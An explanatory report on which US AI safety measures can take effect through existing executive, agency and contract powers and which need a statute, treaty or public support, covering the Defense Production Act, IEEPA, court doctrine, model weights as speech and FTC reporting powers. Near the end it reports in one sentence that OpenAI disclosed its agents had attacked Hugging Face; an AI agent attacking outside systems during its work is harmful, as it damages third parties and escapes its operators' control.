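# Which AI safety measures need a statute, a treaty vote or public support

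## The routes by which a safety measure can take effect

AI safety measures are rules and practices meant to lower the chance that advanced AI systems cause serious harm. They include requirements that developers report what they are building, tests of models before release, controls on the sale of AI chips, limits on the computing power used in training, and pauses in development. In the United States, a company, a federal agency or the president can put some of these into effect with powers they already hold. Others need a vote in Congress or the Senate's consent to a treaty, and some need public support that outlasts the administration that adopted them.

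The two kinds can be very similar, as in model testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) by agreement with their developers, and neither the tests nor the agreements required a vote. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations when it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can test the dangerous capabilities directly.

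An agreement to test a model gives CAISI no power to forbid the model's release. NIST says the tests lead to "voluntary product improvements". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing, after which the developer decides whether to release the model. The government would need a law to give an official the power to block a release.

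### Six routes

The table lists the main routes, roughly in order of how many parties have to agree. The order is rough because a president can make some international agreements alone, with less consent at home than a statute requires.

| Route | Who decides | Whom it binds | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company commitment | The company | The company, for as long as it chooses | The company |
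| Contract with government | The company and an agency | The parties, on the terms they signed | Either party, as the terms allow |
| Executive order | The president | Federal officials and agencies; private firms only through a power the president already has | The same or a later president; Congress, where it delegated the power; the courts |
| Agency rule | An agency acting under a statute | Anyone the statute lets the agency regulate | The agency, by a new rule; Congress; the courts |
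| Statute | Both houses of Congress and the president, or both houses over a veto | Anyone within its terms | A later Congress; the courts, if it breaches the Constitution |
| International agreement | The president and foreign governments, with the Senate or both houses for some forms | The governments that join; firms mostly through domestic law | A government that withdraws, subject to the terms and to its own law |

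Companies can make voluntary commitments quickly, but they can also abandon them easily. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #83* as a set of voluntary commitments. President Trump called it "morally binding". In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks, notes that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. The word "will" appears only where they promise to meet regularly and set standards. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, views the accord more favorably, as a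 path toward self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, though one that leaves questions open.

A company that breaks a public promise may still face consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memorandum from the Institute for Law and AI on the federal powers that might reach frontier AI, defines these, roughly, as material claims or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers. But the FTC would struggle to show that a company had broken the accord, which states what the company believes it should do.

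Contracts are more binding, but only to the extent that the government has something to withhold. As a customer, the government can write safety terms into its purchases. LawAI notes that courts let presidents attach conditions to federal contracts if the conditions are reasonably closely related to economical and efficient procurement, and it expects safety conditions in AI contracts to pass this lenient test. Conditions on grants are harder to impose, because the power to put conditions on federal spending belongs mainly to Congress. A firm can avoid either kind of condition by turning down the money. CFIUS has more power than an ordinary customer because the law requires its agreements to be effective, verifiable and enforceable, and the president can block a transaction that threatens national security. CAISI's testing agreements are not backed by a comparable threat.

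States, as well as Congress, can pass AI safety statutes. California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in 2025. The legislature's vote left open some choices about how to carry out the law, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that these choices will matter for AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad. Congress can override state laws, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that federal lawmakers have not agreed on whether new federal rules should do so.

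### What an executive order adds

Executive orders cause the most confusion of the six routes, because they look like laws and presidents sign them alone. According to a 1957 House committee study quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2001), orders generally govern officials and agencies, and usually affect private individuals only indirectly. The study adds that a president has only the authority over individual citizens that the Constitution or a statute grants. Under the modern version of the rule, as given in *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), an order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated, and signing the order does not enlarge either.

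In Executive Order 14110, President Biden told the Commerce Department to require companies developing certain powerful AI models to report on their training, their security and their safety tests. The order could bind private companies because it relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct and survey industry for national defence. Without the DPA or a similar statute, Biden could only have asked the companies to report.

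President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, openly asks for developers' cooperation. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the text of the order, directs several departments to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The same section states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of new models. A later president could quickly delete that statement, but would still have to find a licensing power in a statute.

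An agency rule also depends on Congress, though indirectly. The agency can bind private firms directly, with penalties, but only within the limits of the statute it administers. Courts rely on legal doctrine to decide how broadly to read such statutes, and their reading often decides cases about a new technology.

### The votes

Four thresholds matter for measures that need Congress:

- To pass a bill: a simple majority of those voting in each house, and then the president's signature.
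- To end debate on a bill in the Senate: three-fifths of all senators, normally 60.
- To override a veto: two-thirds of those voting in each house.
- To consent to a treaty: two-thirds of the senators present.

The 60-vote step exists because Senate rules contain no motion that lets a simple majority end debate and pass a bill. Opponents can therefore filibuster, which means they keep talking or threaten to. The vote to stop them is called cloture, and if it succeeds, at most 30 more hours of consideration are allowed. The Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* notes that most bills are open to at least two filibusters, one on the motion to take up the bill and one on the bill itself. Because the rule counts all senators, an absence has the same effect as a no vote, whereas on a treaty it lowers the number of votes needed.

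The 60-vote threshold is the only one above that senators could change by themselves. It is a Senate rule with no basis in the text of the Constitution, and *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* (Mesa, 2026) explains that 51 senators could bypass it by setting a new precedent. Senators have already done this for nominations. Budget bills can also avoid the threshold through a procedure called reconciliation, but that procedure is strictly limited to spending and taxes, so it would be a poor fit for a licensing scheme for AI models.

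In the Congress that begins in January 2027, Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 needed for cloture. Shutt and Figueroa report in *Schumer Defeats Van Hollen In Closed-Door Vote For US Senate Majority Leader* that the party's senators will soon debate changes to the filibuster, and that Trump expects to veto many of the bills they send him. AP describes Trump as hostile to anything that could hinder the AI industry. Even without the filibuster, an AI safety bill that he vetoed would need the votes of 67 senators and 290 of the 435 representatives to become law, if every member votes.

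If the president supports a safety measure but Congress is stuck, advocates can rely on existing authority, meaning powers that current laws give to a president or agency. If the president opposes the measure, the executive routes are mostly closed because the president directs the agencies that hold those powers. The remaining routes are company commitments, state statutes, and a federal bill with enough support to override a veto or change the president's mind.

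### Lawful, obeyed, lasting

People who argue about whether a measure "needs legislation" often mean different things: whether it is lawful without a vote, whether companies will obey it, or whether it will last. The answers can differ for the same measure.

The lawfulness of the testing framework under Trump's June order, for example, is hardly in doubt, because the framework is voluntary. It is much harder to judge whether companies take part. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finalised the framework by early August 2026 and has kept it confidential, and that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted its Astra model and found the process productive. One company's account of its own participation is weak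 evidence, but it does show that a request can get results when a developer sees some advantage in complying.

Biden's reporting requirement had more legal force but didn't last as long. LawAI found the public arguments against its legality dubious, but conceded that open-ended reporting in peacetime was an unusual use of the DPA. The Commerce Department had begun to require reports by late January 2024. A year later Trump revoked the order, which ended the requirement without a court striking it down. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, now lists the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* as defunct.

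A statute is more durable, meaning that it is more likely to survive a change of government, a lawsuit or a lobbying campaign. Repeal takes another statute, which the 60-vote rule also makes hard to pass. But Congress writes expiry dates into some laws, including most of the DPA, and a law that remains in force can still go unenforced. A statute may also be slow. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) favour government approval of models before release, but worry that the procedures agencies must follow to write rules could be too burdensome for such a fast-moving technology. Advocates of quiet work with officials and advocates of public campaigns probably disagree partly because they weigh speed and durability differently.

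### How much existing powers cover

LawAI's memorandum is the fullest attempt to answer the question about lawfulness for frontier AI as a whole. It uses the term "AI Oversight" for a comprehensive regime in which the US government would:

1. track and license the hardware used to make frontier AI systems;
2. track and license the creation of those systems;
3. license their dissemination, which includes release to the public.

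The memorandum's short answer is that the government could not build all of that from existing authorities. Part of its reasoning, based more on constitutional practice than on any particular statute, is that presidents do not typically create a licensing programme for a transformative technology without Congress, and in most cases should not. Mark and Scher reach a similar answer for release approvals on more strictly legal grounds. They expect courts to require clear authorisation from Congress before an agency takes on a question of that size.

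The "no" applies to the whole regime, and most of LawAI's memorandum discusses parts of it that existing law may authorize. The authorities LawAI considers most promising are the DPA, export controls, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA, which covers transactions with a foreign element in a declared emergency), conditions on federal funding, and the FTC's consumer protection powers. Long shots, such as the Atomic Energy Act and the laws against biological weapons, rank lower. The survey is deliberately over-inclusive, and LawAI ranked the authorities by relevance and how likely the government is to use them. It declined to estimate how any of them would fare in a lawsuit, so inclusion is weak evidence that a court would uphold the measure.

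Existing law covers the three parts unevenly. The Commerce Department already licenses exports of advanced chips, but not domestic sales. For the creation of models, Biden's order showed that the government could at least demand information. Existing law covers release the least. The FTC could bring cases one at a time, and contract terms could bind firms that want federal business. But export controls generally do not apply to published software, so they would mostly not cover a model that a company posts openly on the internet.

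## How to tell whether an existing law covers a measure

LawAI's memorandum assesses a whole regime, but most people who need an answer have one measure in mind and a statute or two that might support it. Five questions settle most of these cases:

1. Does the text of the statute authorise the act itself? Collecting information, licensing an activity and forbidding it are separate powers, and Congress often grants the first without the other two.
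2. Whom does the statute reach? Some laws cover any company in the country, while others cover only exporters, federal contractors or people who deal with foreigners.
3. Is the step so large that courts will demand clear authorisation from Congress?
4. Does the Constitution bar the measure, for instance as a restraint on speech?
5. When does the power expire?

The measure needs a new statute if the answer to either of the first two questions is unfavourable, and usually if the answer to the third is. A constitutional bar is harder to overcome, because an ordinary vote in Congress cannot remove it. An approaching expiry date is the easiest problem to fix, since Congress only has to renew a power it has already granted.

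Many proposals have several parts, such as a duty to report, a test and a power to block release. It is best to ask the questions about each part separately, because a statute that covers the duty to report may not cover the power to block release.

### Text and reach

IEEPA, the emergency law on foreign transactions, shows why the first two questions need separate answers. Once the president has declared an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the law allows him to investigate, regulate, block or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. These powers are strong, but they apply to a limited set of transactions. A president could plausibly use IEEPA to stop a foreign company from renting American computing power, but could hardly use it against a Californian company that trains a model on its own chips. Government lawyers might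 argue that the Californian company's foreign investors bring it under IEEPA, but that reading would extend the law to much of the domestic economy.

Small differences in wording can also decide a case, as they did in the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded that it allow "all lawful use". According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally determined on March 3 that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk". The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered the removal of all Anthropic products from its systems within 180 days and prohibited contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

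The Pentagon used two procurement statutes against Anthropic, which challenged each in a different court. The first statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. On August 27, a federal district court in California ruled that a supplier enforcing its contract terms in good faith did not fit that definition. The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held 2–1 that Anthropic does manipulate Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks.

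ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the appeals judges as saying that the definition turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They did not accuse the company of bad faith. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that they rejected its free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat a contractor's honest and open enforcement of restrictions as this kind of risk. The California judge, Rita Lin, had gone further and found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising the government.

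For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. The D.C. Circuit's ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, and the company says it is considering further review.

In this dispute, the administration used an existing power to punish an AI developer for its safeguards. Under the majority's reasoning, any company that sells the Pentagon a model trained to refuse some requests could be punished in the same way, if the secretary makes the other findings the statute requires. Advocates who argue for reading a national security law broadly should therefore expect officials with different aims to rely on that reading later.

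### When courts demand clear authorisation

The third question comes from the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court's rule that the executive branch needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of vast economic or political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had relied on a seldom-used part of the Clean Air Act to move electricity generation away from coal. The text was arguably broad enough, but six justices held that Congress would not have delegated such a large decision in such vague terms. The Court used the doctrine again in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) to reject President Biden's cancellation of student debt.

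*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended courts' forty-year practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if the judges preferred another one. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, on smaller questions as well as large ones, and on very large questions the agency starts at a disadvantage. Congress can still grant an agency discretion with words such as "appropriate", and courts must then respect the grant within its limits. That helps the case for relying on the DPA, under which the president may act as he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense".

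The Court returned to the major questions doctrine on February 20, 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, a case about IEEPA. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from around the world. The Court ruled 6–3 that IEEPA's power to "regulate" importation does not include a power to impose tariffs. The six justices in the majority disagreed about why:

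| Justices | Does IEEPA authorise tariffs? | Does the major questions doctrine apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | Yes, even to an emergency law |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | No need for it; ordinary interpretation settles the case |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | No, not in foreign affairs and national security |

Lawyers can draw two different lessons about emergency powers over AI from these votes. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) gives the restrictive one. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that "There is no major questions exception to the major questions doctrine", and he applied the doctrine to the president as well as to agencies. On this view, courts would not read a statute more generously because the president had declared an AI emergency. Challengers can also cite a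 lack of precedent, as Roberts did when he stressed that no earlier president had used IEEPA for tariffs.

One argument for the permissive reading is that only three justices signed that part of the opinion. The other six either declined to use the doctrine or would have exempted foreign affairs from it. Tariffs were also an unusually weak case for the government, which conceded that the president has no inherent power to impose them in peacetime. An order blocking a foreign military's access to American AI systems would have a stronger legal basis, because IEEPA expressly lets the president prohibit transactions and the Constitution gives the president responsibilities for defence.

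The three justices who applied the major questions doctrine may not agree on how to treat such an order. Del Terzo (2026) explains the split in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*. For Gorsuch, the authorisation must be clear if the power belongs to Congress and the president has it only by delegation, but delegation is less of a concern if the president has some independent authority over the subject. Barrett treats the doctrine as part of reading a statute in context, so text, history and past practice can together make an authorisation clear enough. Del Terzo uses Gorsuch's approach to predict which statutes are vulnerable to the doctrine because it is easier to apply in advance. Kavanaugh objected that courts have no settled way to say which powers are "inherent" or "independent", which seems a fair criticism.

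Judging by the votes, the permissive reading is more accurate for measures aimed at foreign companies and governments. It offers much less support for measures aimed at American developers. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito all joined the majority in *West Virginia*, so the major questions doctrine probably still has six votes when a rule is purely domestic. The difficult cases fall in between, when a president uses a national defence statute such as the DPA to control what companies do at home.

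### Speech, code and model weights

Even a clear statute must satisfy the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, rules that require official permission before someone may publish. A developer can publish a model by posting its weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with enough hardware can then run or modify it. If weights count as speech, requiring a licence to post them could be a prior restraint.

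The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon for export purposes. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. A panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court sided with him in 1999. It reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, and that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion over publication. But the court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing.

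Other courts were more willing to let the government restrict code. In 1996 a district court in Washington upheld the State Department's refusal to let Philip Karn export a disk of encryption code, although the department had not restricted a printed book containing the same code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that source code is protected speech, but said national security interests can outweigh that protection. A year later the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court treated code as both speech and a working tool, and allowed the government to regulate what the tool does.

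These rulings make it hard to say how a court would treat model weights. Part of Bernstein's case was that cryptographers read source code. Nobody can read billions of weights that way, so they are closer to the compiled programs on which the Ninth Circuit panel expressly took no position. But researchers publish weights so that others can study and build on them, and a court might view that as scientific communication. A ban on posting one class of model, supported by evidence of a specific danger, would have a reasonable chance of surviving a legal challenge. A system that let officials decide at their discretion whether to allow each open release would be much closer to what the panel rejected in Bernstein's case.

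IEEPA does not let the president regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials. When the first Trump administration tried to ban TikTok under IEEPA, federal courts blocked it because of that exception, as Del Terzo recounts. Congress then passed a law in 2024 specifically for apps controlled by foreign adversaries, and the Supreme Court upheld it. The Court assumed that the law raised a First Amendment issue but accepted the national security justification.

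IEEPA is therefore a doubtful basis for restricting openly published weights, and a statute with a specific finding of danger is a better one. Rules on selling access to a model over the internet should face fewer speech objections, because the developer keeps the weights and provides a service. But a rule about which answers a model may give would raise the speech problem again.

### The Defense Production Act and its expiry dates

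The DPA comes up in most discussions of existing authority over AI because it reaches domestic companies. The original law, which Congress passed for the Korean War, had seven titles, of which three remain:

- Title I allows the president to make companies accept certain contracts and put them ahead of other work, and to allocate materials, services and facilities.
- Title III covers loans, purchases and other financial help to expand production.
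- Title VII is a mixture. It includes section 705, the information-gathering power behind Biden's reporting rule; section 708, on voluntary agreements within an industry; and the president's power to block foreign acquisitions after a CFIUS review.

Congress has renewed the expiring powers at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The 2014 and 2019 renewals lasted five and six years, but recent ones have been far shorter. The powers lapsed at the end of September 2025. In November, a stopgap law revived them until January 30, 2026, and the annual defence authorisation act then extended them to September 30, 2026. During the lapse, the Commerce Department could not have used section 705 to make new demands on AI developers. Section 708 and the power to block foreign acquisitions continued because they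 are among the few provisions with no expiry date.

Congress has since extended the DPA again, through a stopgap funding law. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that Trump signed the law in early September 2026, after votes of 90–6 in the Senate and 370–48 in the House. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defence production among the authorities that the law extends. The new expiry date is very probably December 11, 2026, because the law's funding runs to that day and an August draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) placed the DPA extension next to others with the same date.

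Another short extension is quite possible. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) describes another stopgap into early 2027 as one of Congress's main options, and does not rule out a partial government shutdown. A safety measure that depends on the DPA could therefore lose its legal basis over a spending dispute unrelated to AI.

The main proposal for a longer renewal, H.R. 7688, would also narrow the law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would extend the expiring powers to September 30, 2031, but would let the president use Title I only in a national emergency that he has declared, a natural disaster that he has declared under the Stafford Act, or a public health emergency. At present he mostly needs to make findings about national defence and the scarcity of the material in question.

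The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but as of mid-August no senator had introduced a companion bill. Representative Warren Davidson, the House bill's lead sponsor, also tried to attach its text to the annual defence bill through an amendment (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026).

The new conditions would constrain a president less than they may appear to, because the president decides when to declare a national emergency. Trump, for example, declared several to support his tariffs. But the bill would at least require a public declaration before a president could use Title I against AI companies, and opponents could contest that declaration. The emergency condition applies only to Title I, so it would not by itself stop the government from collecting information under section 705.

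### A worked example: licensing large training runs

Suppose a president signs an executive order requiring companies in the United States to get a licence from the Commerce Department before starting any training run above 10^26 FLOP (total arithmetic operations). Biden's order used the same threshold, but only to decide who had to report.

The order is hard to justify on the first question, because no federal statute mentions licences for training AI models. Section 705 supports only demands for information. LawAI describes how the government could build a partial licensing scheme from Title I by allocating scarce chips only to companies that met its conditions, but calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the law and thinks it unlikely. Title I exists to get scarce goods to the national defence, and an order that kept a company from using chips it already owned would serve a very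 different purpose.

Of the main candidate laws, only the DPA covers all the runs that the president wants to license. Export controls apply when chips, software or technical data go to foreigners. IEEPA might support a licence for a foreign customer that rents an American data centre, but not for an American developer that uses its own. An order based only on those two laws would miss most of the runs.

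Courts would almost certainly treat the step as a major question, since officials would be deciding whether some of the country's largest companies may build their next products. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett would require clear authorisation and not find it. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson might not apply the major questions doctrine but still conclude that a power to allocate materials does not include a power to license research. The government would have its best chance with Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito, if it could persuade them that the order was a national security measure, but it would need two more votes even if it won all three.

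The president also could not easily rely on his own constitutional powers. In 1952, President Truman seized the steel mills to prevent a threatened strike from stopping production during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him. A president without a comparable emergency would probably have a weaker case.

The First Amendment is probably a smaller obstacle, because a training run happens before anyone publishes anything and a limit on computation does not depend on the model's output. The First Amendment risk would grow if the Commerce Department attached conditions about the viewpoints in that output or about open release. Title I will very probably lapse on December 11 unless Congress acts, and the next president could revoke the order on the first day in office.

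The licence therefore needs a statute, though an order without one could still have some effect. The government had collected an estimated $170 billion in IEEPA tariffs, according to Arnold & Porter, by the time the Supreme Court ruled that it had no authority to impose them. Some developers might likewise apply for licences or postpone a training run while a lawsuit went ahead. But a court can also block an order at the outset, as courts did with the TikTok ban, and a company that expected to win would have little reason to change its plans for long.

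A president who wanted a measure that would survive a legal challenge could require reports on the same training runs instead of a licence. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) explicitly covers reporting requirements and applies to American developers. The main concerns would then be how much information the president demands and when the DPA expires.

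## Reporting duties

The federal government has used section 705 on frontier AI developers once. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing or planning to develop "dual-use foundation models" and from anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster. The order defined these models roughly as large general-purpose models that are good, or could easily become good, at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons.

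### From a survey to a proposed rule

Commerce gave the job to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls and surveys industries that matter to defence. On January 26, 2024, less than three months after Biden signed the order, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. It could move this fast because section 705 lets the president demand information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and a 2012 executive order had already delegated that power to Commerce.

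BIS then tried to turn the survey into a standing duty. On September 11, 2024, it published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). The rule would have covered American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and anyone else located in the United States, if they crossed either of two thresholds:

- a training run of more than 10^26 operations;
- a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second for AI training, and networking faster than 300 gigabits per second.

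A cluster at the threshold speed, running at its theoretical maximum, would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations. The cluster threshold would therefore have covered companies with the hardware for a reportable training run, even if they had not planned one.

The reporting process had four steps:

1. Every quarter, a company would email BIS if it had crossed a threshold or planned to within six months.
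2. BIS would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
3. The company would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer, and seven days to answer any request for clarification.
4. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop.

The questions had to cover the company's training activities and how it secured them, who owned and held the model weights and how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. BIS could also ask for other information about safety, reliability or national security risks. The proposal would not have let BIS stop a training run or delay a release.

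BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that answering would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. It expected the number of companies to grow.

Comments closed on October 11, 2024. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) shows that Commerce's spring 2025 agenda still listed the proposal at the "Final Rule Stage". The listing was probably a leftover, since the rule's main purpose was to carry out the revoked order. BIS does not appear to have finished the rule since. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described federal AI policy as largely voluntary, which suggests that no mandatory reporting rule had taken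 effect.

Trump's revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but left the underlying power in place. Commerce could send developers a new survey within months if a president wanted one. Biden's officials took more than ten months to publish a proposed rule. Writing the rule sooner might have made the reporting duty more durable, because BIS would have had to issue another rule to remove it.

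### The objection that the DPA is about production

Critics argued that Biden had used a law about production to regulate a technology. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, makes this argument most fully. Section 705 lets the president demand information only as needed to enforce or administer the DPA. She reads the DPA as a law for ensuring that the country has the goods its defence requires, and AI was not in short supply. She thinks the reports were better suited to preparing future regulation than to producing or protecting anything the military needed. She also suggests that courts might treat the duty as a major question, given its possible cost to companies and the many AI bills in state legislatures.

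Two writers from Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, made a similar case in *Fabricating an artificial emergency isn’t intelligent*, published in The Hill. They described the DPA as a law for preventing shortages in wars and emergencies, and argued that oversight this broad should be left to Congress. In *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*, the National Taxpayers Union doubted that AI was vital to national defence and warned of a "backdoor licensing regime".

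The duty also broke with past practice because Biden wanted reports "on an ongoing basis". According to LawAI, BIS had mostly used section 705 for one-time surveys of an industry, and its last survey of the AI sector was in 1994. President George H. W. Bush criticized even these surveys in 1992, saying that using section 705 to collect such data in peacetime would intrude on American businesses.

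Section 705, now the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, covers "any person", with or without a government contract. The president may require reports and "the keeping of such records" as he finds necessary or appropriate, "in his discretion". The text doesn't limit him to one-off surveys, and a duty to keep records is by nature continuing. In 2003, Congress added that the power "includes" studies of whether American industry can support the national defence, which suggests that such studies are one permitted use among several.

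The government can also cite a precedent for using section 705 to support regulation as well as production. In the early 1950s, the Office of Price Stabilization, which ran price controls during the Korean War, collected information under that section. But the DPA's price controls lapsed long ago, so the government would still have to connect any new reports to the parts of the law that remain.

Commerce's proposed rule made that connection much better than Biden's order did. Mehra quotes the order's general language about fraud, bias and job losses. In the proposed rule, BIS argued instead that makers of military aircraft, surveillance equipment and cybersecurity software were already building AI into their products. It said the government therefore needed to know who was developing the most capable models, whether those models were reliable and secure enough for defence, and what an adversary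 might do with them.

The Congressional Research Service notes that in June 2026 Trump directed national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. That makes the National Taxpayers Union's earlier doubt about AI's military importance harder to defend.

Mehra concedes that section 705's wording is broad, and she thinks an order focused on specific foreign threats could be lawful. Her examples include requiring developers to evaluate and train their models to counter cyberattacks, which is a heavier burden than filling in a questionnaire. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the purpose a president gives for the reports. The major questions argument looks weak for a duty this small. BIS estimates that reporting would take the whole industry 5,000 hours a year, which comes to $1.5 million even at $300 an hour, although a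 company preparing detailed safety reports might well dispute that estimate.

A court would probably uphold a reporting duty with a clear defence purpose, though its indefinite duration would be most open to challenge. Section 705 also requires the president to issue regulations ensuring that officials first define an inquiry's scope and purpose, and that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. Companies might use the second condition to challenge a request. A developer that had given its test results to CAISI, for example, could argue that BIS should get them from there.

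### The Federal Trade Commission's two tools

The FTC also has a power, with no expiry date, to order companies to file "annual or special reports" about their business, conduct and practices under section 6(b) of the FTC Act. It does not need to suspect that a company has broken the law. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court compared this kind of power to that of a grand jury, which can investigate simply to check that nothing is wrong.

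The FTC can also require reports under section 6(b) repeatedly. For decades it has used such orders to collect sales and advertising figures from the largest cigarette companies, and it publishes the totals. It also used this power in January 2024 to order Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to explain the partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers, and its staff published a report a year later. An order about safety incidents or unreleased models would be a newer use, but the statute's words "conduct" and "practices" are broad.

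The FTC uses section 5 of the FTC Act to bring cases against companies that deceive consumers. Section 5 also bans unfair practices, which are those that cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. It contains no general duty to report, but most cases end in settlements, which often last 20 years and can require the company to have outside assessments and report to the FTC.

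An official confirmed on September 30, 2026, that the FTC is conducting an industry-wide probe of AI laboratories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. Axios reports in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* that the probe began before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such a probe could lead to a study, cases against individual companies, or neither. Its existence is not evidence that any of the laboratories broke the law.

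### What these powers cannot readily supply

People who want reporting duties often want the public to see the reports, and section 705 is a poor tool for that. If a company asks for confidentiality, officials may not publish its information unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of the national defence. An official who wilfully discloses it anyway can go to prison for up to a year. BIS planned to treat every submission under its rule as confidential. A reasonable argument for secrecy is that a file showing where the most capable models are and how their owners protect them would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service. The FTC has more freedom to publish, but it must leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information, which would probably include most of what a laboratory knows about an unreleased model.

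Agencies also cannot create much protection for employees who report what their company leaves out of its reports. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, a comment from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asked BIS to add a voluntary reporting path for company staff and third parties. BIS could have opened one without Congress, but neither section 705 nor the FTC Act stops a company from firing an employee who uses it. Other federal laws protect some whistleblowers, such as people who report securities fraud and employees of federal contractors who report a specific danger to public safety connected with the contract. An engineer worried about a test of an unreleased commercial model might not fit either description.

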